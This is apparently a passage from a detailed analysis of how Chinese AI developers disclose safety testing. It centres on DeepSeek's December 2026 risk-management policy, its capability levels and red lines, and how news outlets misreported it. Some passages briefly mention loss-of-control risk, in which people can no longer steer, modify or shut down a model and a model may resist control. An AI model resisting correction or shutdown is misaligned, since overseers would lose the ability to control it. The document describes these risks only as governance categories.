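The study did not count general statements. DeepSeek, for example, says in its public explanation of its training methods that it runs safety evaluations and adversarial tests. According to Arab48, the study measures what an outside reader can verify, and a statement like that gives neither a score to check nor the model it applies to. Excluding it makes sense when counting disclosures, but for someone estimating how much testing happens, it is still weak evidence that DeepSeek does some.

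The count also leaves out outside tests that only the testers have published, such as CAICT's 15 assessments. Another example is Concordia AI's monitoring site, which plots safety against capability for 47 Chinese and American models, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. A buyer could learn something about a model's safety from either source, even if the developer had published nothing.

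SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's result to the model's other sizes and versions. This makes technical sense because a smaller version may refuse dangerous requests less reliably than the large one the developer tested. But the rule lowers the rate for a company that releases many sizes. If a developer releases one model in eight sizes and publishes a safety result only for the largest, its rate is 1 in 8 if we count releases and 1 in 1 if we count model families.

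The effect on the whole study depends on how the 31 results are spread. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the 857 releases belong to 200 families:

| Families that contain the 31 results | Rate by family | Rate by release |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 15.5% | 3.6% |
| 15 | 7.5% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 3.6% |

Counting families would raise the rate more than fourfold if every result came from a different family, but would lower it if a few families accounted for most of the results. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank the companies on safety, because the companies name versions and sizes differently.

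The study gives no comparable figure for US developers. Reuters notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or model cards for *some* major launches, but a fair comparison would have to include their small and research models too, and many of those might also lack a matching result. The 3.6% is therefore evidence that Chinese disclosure is rare, but not of how much rarer it is than American disclosure.

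According to SemiAnalysis, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests that spanned cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This is more useful for comparing frontier safety than a finding that depends on how small models are counted.

### How the finding changed in the retelling

China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) has an accurate headline, but two Russian headlines went further. ПРАЙМ's *Reuters* (2026) said that Chinese companies were hiding the truth about their models' safety, which implies that they had results to hide. SecurityLab's headline said that China had thrown out its safety rules to beat Silicon Valley, which suggests that nobody was testing. The SecurityLab article itself explains that the figures don't show a lack of internal tests.

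The Taiwanese news site UDN (聯合新聞網) introduced two errors in the body of its report, *路透：中國AI開發商僅對3.6%已發表模型公布安全測試*. It says that *another* nine models (另有9個) had results by launch, but the nine are among the 31. It also says that no major Chinese developer had published frontier-model tests covering cyber, biological *or* (或) loss-of-control risks. Readers would take "or" to mean that there were no such tests at all, but three of the nine launch documents included cyber or biological tests.

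Singapore's Zaobao reported both points correctly in Chinese, in *研究公司称中国AI开发商只为一小部分模型公布安全测试结果*. Reuters' own French version, Baptista's *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats* (2026), also reported both correctly and explicitly states that the study assesses public disclosure rather than internal testing. Although labelled as a machine translation, it was more reliable in this case than a newspaper's Chinese version.

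### Chinese evidence in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. For the summer edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), it collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies, including Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. Seven reviewers then graded each company in six areas.

The institute combined public material, such as model cards and research papers, with a questionnaire meant to fill gaps in what companies publish. In its summary of the method, the institute doesn't say which languages its staff searched or whether the questionnaire was available in Chinese. The reviewers worked from evidence that the institute had gathered on each company, though one of them, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing and may have noticed omissions.

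Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned the questionnaire. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Mistral did not, so Chinese companies weren't the only ones that failed to respond. Not responding can lower a company's score in two ways, because the institute has no answers from the company and also counts taking part in the survey as one of its 37 indicators. Still, Z.ai scored only 0.88 overall against Alibaba's 0.87, which suggests that answering did not help Z.ai much.

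The Future of Life Institute has often described missing evidence carefully. Its table on how thoroughly companies probe their models for dangerous abilities, *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), used the entries "No tests reported" and "None mentioned", which both describe what a company has made public. The 2026 edition similarly says that each of the three Chinese companies "has no published framework". But it also says that none of the three has a clear governance structure or whistleblowing channel. That is a claim about how the companies work internally, and the institute had no questionnaire answers from DeepSeek or Alibaba to support it.

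For safety frameworks, Z.ai and Alibaba each received D- and DeepSeek received F, though no published framework was found for any of them. Alibaba had failed in this area in December 2025, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*, so its grade rose without a published framework. Reviewers choose their own weights, so the change may reflect their judgment more than anything Alibaba did.

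The institute says the three companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. This means reviewers gave some credit for state-imposed duties even when they could not read a company policy. All three failed in risk assessment, where the index grades tests carried out rather than promises. An F doesn't show whether the reviewers believed no tests existed or just hadn't seen any.

### The claim about the Seoul commitments

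The 2025 claim by AI Frontiers that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments is hard to check, because the article doesn't name the companies, specify which promise each one broke, or describe a search. It says it is largely based on the paper by Singer and colleagues, which is mainly about CnAISDA, not individual developers' conduct. Taken alone, the claim is the opinion of people who know the field.

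Other evidence supports part of it. Z.ai had pledged in Seoul to publish a safety framework, but the Future of Life Institute found none in December 2025 or in its summer edition, after the company had answered the questionnaire. A company with a public framework would presumably have mentioned it in its answers. According to the LessWrong post, none of the leading Chinese companies had published a safety policy.

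Z.ai promised to publish a framework, so keeping one private would break the promise just as writing none would. The claim that Z.ai did not publish one could be wrong only if the researchers missed a public document.

The claim is less certain for the other signatories because the index grades only three Chinese developers. It is also hard to assess for promises other than publication. For example, the commitments require a company to withhold a model whose risks it can't mitigate, but if the company has never had such a model, outsiders can't easily tell whether it would have kept that promise.

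The claim also needs a date. On 15 August 2026, the newsletter Inferential Gap (2026) credited Z.ai with making two of the most significant frontier safety moves by any Chinese developer in little more than a month. These moves may not fulfil the Seoul commitments, but a researcher writing in December 2026 would have to check Z.ai again before repeating a claim from 2025.

### How much a failed search should change one's mind

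Let $p$ be the probability, before searching, that a document exists, and $r$ the probability that the search finds it if it does. A search can fail in two ways. Either the document exists and the researcher misses it, with probability $p(1-r)$, or it doesn't exist, with probability $1-p$. The chance that it exists after a failed search is the first of these divided by their sum:

$$P(\text{exists}\mid\text{not found})=\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+1-p}$$

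Suppose a researcher starts out thinking that a policy is as likely to exist as not, so $p = 0.5$. A search of a company's English site and a few technical papers might find such a document 60% of the time, while one that also covers Chinese pages, filings and WeChat might succeed 90% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real company:

$$r=0.6:\quad \frac{0.5\times0.4}{0.5\times0.4+0.5}=\frac{0.20}{0.70}\approx 29\%$$

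$$r=0.9:\quad \frac{0.5\times0.1}{0.5\times0.1+0.5}=\frac{0.05}{0.55}\approx 9\%$$

If the weaker search finds nothing, there is still more than a one in four chance that the policy exists. Two independent searches with $r = 0.6$ would together find an existing document 84% of the time, and if both found nothing, the chance that it exists would fall to about 14%. Two people who search only in English would lower the chance by less, because their searches are not independent and both will miss the same Chinese page.

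The answer also depends on whether "exists" means "exists in public". A search can't find a private test report, so $r$ is zero and the formula returns $p$ unchanged. If the company might have published, $r$ is the chance that it publishes a test it has done, multiplied by the chance that the researcher finds the published result. With a 20% chance of publication and a 90% chance of finding it, $r = 0.18$. Starting again from $p = 0.5$, the chance that the company did the test falls only to about 45%, so a search thorough enough to make a public policy unlikely is still weak evidence against private testing.

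A team can estimate $r$ by testing its own search. One member lists, say, 20 Chinese safety documents known to exist, including some that are hard to find. Another member looks for them using the team's normal procedure, without seeing the list. If the second person finds 12 of the 20, $r$ is roughly 0.6. The estimate will be too high if the list contains only documents that were easy to find.

### Should an unpublished policy count for nothing?

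Some researchers would give a company no credit for a policy that outsiders can't read. Outsiders can't check a private policy, and credit for it would reward companies for merely saying they have one. Withholding credit also gives companies a reason to publish. A company can rewrite a private policy on the day of a launch without anyone noticing, whereas employees, customers and reporters can hold it to a public one. The LessWrong post objects to DeepSeek's lack of transparency even if the rumour of private tests is true.

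The objection to a zero is that it doesn't distinguish a company that keeps its safety tests private from one that runs none. Private tests can still stop a dangerous release. The remedy also differs, since the first company needs to publish and the second needs to start testing. The distinction matters particularly in China, where much of the reporting goes to the state. In its December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that binding rules on content labelling and incident reporting, together with voluntary standards, gave Chinese companies "stronger baseline accountability" on some indicators than their Western counterparts.

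The two views conflict mainly because they are trying to put two measurements into one number. A dataset can record disclosure and practice separately. Here is how four imaginary companies would score on a single question, whether they test for biological risk:

| What the researcher knows | Disclosure | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| The company published its results | 1 | 1 |
| An outside assessor confirms the test, but the results are private | 0 | 1 |
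| Nothing either way | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| The company says it did not test | 0 | 0 |

The no-credit rule is right for the disclosure column. If it were also used to score practice, the last three companies would get the same score, even though one tested, one did not, and it is unknown whether the other did.

The range in the third row can benefit a company that does nothing, because its practice is recorded as unknown. Asking the company directly reduces this problem. If it refuses to answer a specific question about biological testing, a researcher can reasonably lean towards the bottom of the range, since a company with good results usually has reason to show them. This inference is weaker when a Chinese company ignores a questionnaire from a foreign nonprofit, because it may never answer such requests.

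How to use the range depends on the decision. A hospital choosing a model can treat "unknown" as zero, because it needs evidence of safety before relying on the product. A researcher who writes that a named company does no testing is making a factual accusation, which needs more support than an empty search result.

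## DeepSeek's December 2026 risk policy as a test case

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek posted a risk policy in the transparency centre (透明度中心) of its website. That summer the Future of Life Institute had found no published safety framework from the company and had graded it F in that area. The South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* had reported earlier, citing one unnamed person, that DeepSeek tested its models for such risks internally. The policy is a good test of the distinctions made so far because red lines, *shikong* and *anquan pinggu* all appear in Chinese accounts of it.

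### Recording the document

*DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, an article on the technology news site ITHome (IT之家), gives the document's title as 《DeepSeek AI 系统性风险管理政策摘要》, "Summary of the DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy". The word 摘要 (summary) suggests that DeepSeek has a longer internal version, so a detail missing from the published text, such as a numerical limit, may still be in the full policy.

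The title contains neither 安全 (*anquan*) nor 前沿 ("frontier"), so a title search for either word would miss the document. According to ITHome, DeepSeek uses 系统性风险 ("systemic risk") as its collective name for what others also call frontier risks. Some news sites call the document a "report", including the Chinese financial site CFi.CN in a short item, *DeepSeek因网络安全风险或不再全面开源* (2026), so a coder could file it with model reports.

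TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) links to the policy as a PDF on one of DeepSeek's file servers. The file's name is a string of 64 letters and digits, the length of a SHA-256 hash. If DeepSeek's system computes the name from the file's contents, a revised policy will have a new address, and the old link may still lead to the old version. A researcher can check whether the name is a hash of the contents by computing the PDF's SHA-256 hash and comparing the two.

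It is less certain which languages DeepSeek published the policy in. A Chinese text very likely exists, since ITHome summarized the policy in detail. An English one is possible, since DeepSeek's *Transparency*, a page listing the company's released models, was already in English in April 2026. Foreign news sites also quoted the policy within a day, but their reporters may have translated the quotations themselves. TechNode and ITHome mention neither an English version nor a clause on which language prevails. The wording examined below comes from press accounts rather than the PDF.

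### Four risk areas and three levels

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists the same four "systemic risks", except that its weapons category also includes radiological and nuclear threats. The code also calls for signatories to publish a summary of their safety framework in some circumstances. DeepSeek may well have drawn on the code.

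*И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, instead calls the policy a direct result of changes inside China, including version 3.0 of TC260's framework. The timing fits, but the article gives no other evidence, and the policy's list of risks looks more European than Chinese.

DeepSeek sorts each new model into one of three levels by comparing it with other companies' models as well as open ones already in circulation. Let $c$ be the model's capability in one risk area, $o$ that of the strongest open-weight model, and $f$ that of the leading models worldwide, which companies usually offer only through their own services. The fullest Chinese account is by Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, written for the business news outlet Yicai. Together with ITHome's, it gives these conditions for releasing a model's weights:

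| Level | Capability | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | $c < o$ | Pass the applicable *anquan pinggu* |
| L2 | $o \leq c < f$ | Red-line analysis, strict mitigation and committee approval; consider a staged release |
| L3 | $c \geq f$ | Red-line analysis that shows a sufficient margin of safety, an internal record and committee approval |

DeepSeek sets the level separately for each risk area. A model could be L1 for chemistry and L3 for cyberattacks, even if it trails the leading models in general rankings.

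DeepSeek also decides separately whether to offer a model online and whether to release its weights. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), a careful account from a Brazilian magazine, explains that approval for the website or API does not authorize a download. The online service's filters don't come with the weights, so DeepSeek switches those filters off when it tests models for open release.

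Liu and TechNode say every open-weight candidate must take these tests, while ITHome mentions the requirement only under L2. The wider reading is more likely, because DeepSeek's reason for the tests applies at every level and ITHome's summary is shorter.

The L1 condition uses the phrase *anquan pinggu* again. Liu writes of "applicable" assessments (适用的安全评估), which could mean the content checks that regulators require, DeepSeek's tests in the four risk areas, or both. A coder can credit L1 models with testing for severe risks if Liu is right that every open-weight candidate undergoes the unfiltered tests, but not on the basis of the phrase *anquan pinggu* alone.

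### Levels that move

Unlike most US capability thresholds, DeepSeek's levels depend on what other models can do, so a model's level can change without any change to the model.

Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a test of cyberattack skills and the leading closed model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 70 is L2. If a competitor then releases the weights of a model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs red-line analysis. Similarly, a model that scores 80 is L3 until a US company launches one that scores 90.

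The argument for such a scheme is that a release adds little danger if anyone can already download a more capable model. The argument against it is that if a competitor published a dangerous model without proper tests, DeepSeek could then publish a slightly weaker one at L1, giving attackers a second dangerous model to choose from. A fixed threshold would not rise with competitors' releases.

Under this scheme, if DeepSeek's models stay slightly behind the leading closed models in all four areas, none will reach L3, however dangerous they become. The L2 conditions would then matter more in practice than the L3 rule. TechNode, ITHome and Liu don't name the reference models or describe how DeepSeek would measure a competitor's closed system. DeepSeek can probably test such a system only with the competitor's filters in place, which could make it look weaker than it is and push DeepSeek's own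 model into a higher level.

### The key phrases in Chinese

ITHome and Liu agree on the substance of the L3 rule but word it differently, so at least one of them is paraphrasing.

| English | ITHome | Liu |
|---|---|---|
| Red line | 安全红线 | 风险红线 |
| Sufficient margin of safety | 充分的安全裕度 | 充分的安全缓冲空间 |
| Rule on L3 weights | 不得公开模型权重 | 只有……才可以开源发布 |

In Liu's account, *shikong* (失控) means what English readers would expect, that people may lose the ability to steer a model reliably, modify it or shut it down. The European code defines loss of control in nearly the same words. DeepSeek has separate categories for people who use a model to attack computers or develop weapons, so its loss-of-control category doesn't include misuse, whereas TC260's phrase about weapons knowledge does. The definition is narrower than Li Qiang's because it excludes ordinary errors. It is slightly wider than Google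 DeepMind's scenarios of models that resist control because it also covers systems that are too fast for people to stop.

CFi.CN lists the same risk as 人类控制力丧失, literally "loss of human control power", and never uses 失控. The phrase looks like a translation back into Chinese of the English "loss of human control". CFi.CN also covers the same points as Actualno in much the same order, including a remark about why open-weight models attract hackers. Both probably relied on the same English report, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other. A Chinese news item isn't necessarily closer to a Chinese document than a foreign news item is.

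For the margin, ITHome uses 安全裕度, an engineering term for the distance between a system's expected load and the load at which it fails. Liu's phrase means "safety buffer space". In the notation used earlier for red lines, let $h$ be the risk that remains after DeepSeek's precautions and $h^{*}$ the red line. The L3 rule then requires

$$h^{*} - h \geq \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest margin that counts as sufficient. This is stricter than a rule against crossing the red line, because a model just short of the line would also fail. The precautions that count towards $h$ have to be ones that remain in the download, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests.

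Actualno's translation of this rule leaves out "sufficient", so any documented margin would seem to be enough. TechNode keeps "sufficient" but doesn't say that the "documented evidence" is internal, so readers might expect DeepSeek to publish it. ITHome and Liu both describe an internal record (内部记录), which outsiders may never see.

### Does "may not proceed" forbid release?

In Actualno's Bulgarian quotation of the L3 rule, open-weight release "may be terminated" unless the red-line analysis ends with an internally documented margin of safety. "Terminated" fits poorly because the rule concerns models that DeepSeek hasn't released yet, and no company can recall weights that people have downloaded. The English wording it was translated from was probably "may not proceed unless".

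In English, "may not" can mean "is not allowed to" or "might not". An "unless" clause makes the first reading more likely, as in "visitors may not enter unless accompanied". If a journalist drops the condition and writes that DeepSeek "may not release" its best models, the phrase sounds like a forecast.

The Chinese accounts are clearer. ITHome uses 不得, which means "must not" and is the usual word for a prohibition in Chinese laws. Liu uses 只有……才可以, which means "may only … if", and adds that if the risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek "will not proceed with" (将不推进) the release. Neither account uses 可能不 ("might not") or 可以不 ("may choose not to"). The best reading is therefore that DeepSeek forbids itself to release L3 weights unless it can show the margin.

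DeepSeek has the most discretion in deciding whether a model meets that condition. Actualno quotes DeepSeek as saying that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement in frontier safety and on emerging international discussion. Delo.ua's *DeepSeek обмежить доступ до своїх найпотужніших моделей ШІ через ризик кібератак*, a Ukrainian article based on The Wall Street Journal, adds that experts have not reached a consensus. According to Delo.ua, DeepSeek adopted the limits as a precaution until there are settled global rules, and will revise them as expert opinion and international agreements develop.

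None of these accounts gives a value for $h^{*}$ or $\delta$. DeepSeek's rule has two of the three parts required by the test for a checkable limit, an action and a decision-maker, but no reported measurable trigger.

An ethics committee for AI science and technology (人工智能科技伦理委员会) makes the decisions. Liu reports that it has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, from DeepSeek's management, *anquan*, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It invites outside experts when necessary. China's 2023 trial measures on ethics review also require such committees to have at least seven members, so DeepSeek may have formed the committee partly to satisfy regulators. The reported membership is mostly internal, so people with a stake in a launch will help decide whether it is safe enough. Liu doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with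 commercial interests.

If a model fails the condition, DeepSeek could delay its release, substitute another version or limit some of its capabilities, according to Inc. Russia, a business news site. DeepSeek could also offer the model online if it approved that channel separately.

The L3 rule therefore fairly closely matches METR's category of conditions for halting deployment, but only for the weights. ITHome reports that the policy covers systemic risks over a model's whole life cycle, but the specific rules that ITHome and Liu describe apply at release. Neither reports a commitment to stop training or to protect unreleased weights from theft.

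### What the headlines changed

Kommersant's *DeepSeek ограничит выпуск ИИ-моделей с открытым кодом* (2026) has two conflicting titles. The Russian newspaper's headline says that DeepSeek *will restrict* the release of open models, while the title in the browser tab says that it *might not publish* them (может не публиковать). The tab title is a forecast, because Russian can distinguish the two meanings of "may not" by word order, and "cannot publish" would be не может публиковать.

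"Might not publish" is a reasonable forecast, because nobody knows whether DeepSeek will build an L3 model that fails the test, but it isn't what DeepSeek promised. "Will restrict" is harder to defend unless it refers to the new conditions. Exame states that DeepSeek has neither closed a particular model nor abandoned open distribution. A dataset that recorded "DeepSeek closes its models, December 2026" based on a headline would be wrong.

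Clubic's *Craintes sur l'IA*, a French retelling of a Reuters report, changes what the L3 rule restricts. It says DeepSeek will not *deploy* a model that exceeds the world's best systems until it has found a safety margin. Deployment normally includes the website and API, so a French reader would think the rule keeps the model offline altogether. Clubic also writes "exceeds", although the level begins at "matches".

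Other writers reverse the burden of proof. Faisal (2026) writes in *DeepSeek May Stop Open-Sourcing Its Most Powerful AI Models Over Safety Fears* that DeepSeek may withhold models "if they cross its 'red lines'". Under the reported rule, DeepSeek must withhold an L3 model's weights unless it can show that the model is safely short of the lines. An inconclusive test therefore blocks release, whereas Faisal's version would allow it. Kulikova's Russian-language *DeepSeek ограничит открытый доступ к своим мощным ИИ-моделям* has the same problem and also narrows the danger to models that are "ready to help" in cyberattacks.

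Faisal also describes the four risk areas as four red lines. ITHome and Liu treat a red line as a limit that DeepSeek measures risk against, and an area such as cyberattacks isn't a limit by itself. A coder who followed Faisal would report that DeepSeek has published its red lines, but these accounts identify only the subjects the red lines cover.

The point of one sentence seems to have changed completely between two accounts. Exame quotes DeepSeek, in the magazine's own free translation, as saying that the question is rarely whether to release a model, but through which channel and under what conditions. In context, this defends releasing models, and a reader would conclude that release remains DeepSeek's normal course. Faisal, who appears to be paraphrasing the same sentence, writes that DeepSeek acknowledged risks so serious that the question is "no longer simply whether to release them",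 which would make a reader think the company was having doubts about release.

### The coding table

In the table below, "stated" means at least one press account attributes the point directly to DeepSeek or its policy. "Inferred" means the reported wording supports the entry but doesn't establish it. "Unknown" means the press accounts don't answer the question. The PDF may well answer several of these unknowns.

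| Question | Entry | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did DeepSeek publish the policy? | 3 December 2026 | Stated | Liu |
| Is there a longer internal version? | Probably | Inferred | 摘要 in the title |
| Is there an official English text? | – | Unknown | – |
| Which language prevails? | – | Unknown | – |
| Which risks does it cover? | Cyber, chemical and biological, manipulation, loss of control | Stated | TechNode, Liu |
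| What sets the levels? | Comparison with other models, area by area | Stated | TechNode, ITHome, Liu |
| Which open-weight candidates does DeepSeek test without service filters? | All | Stated | TechNode, Liu |
| May DeepSeek release L3 weights without a sufficient margin? | No | Stated | ITHome, Liu |
| What do the red lines rest on? | Mainly expert judgement | Stated | Actualno, Delo.ua |
| What are the red lines' values? | – | Unknown | – |
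| Who judges whether the margin is sufficient? | DeepSeek's ethics committee | Inferred | Liu, on committee approval |
| Must DeepSeek publish a model's level or test results? | – | Unknown | – |
| Does the policy require a halt to training? | – | Unknown | – |
| Did DeepSeek close an existing model? | No | Stated | Exame |
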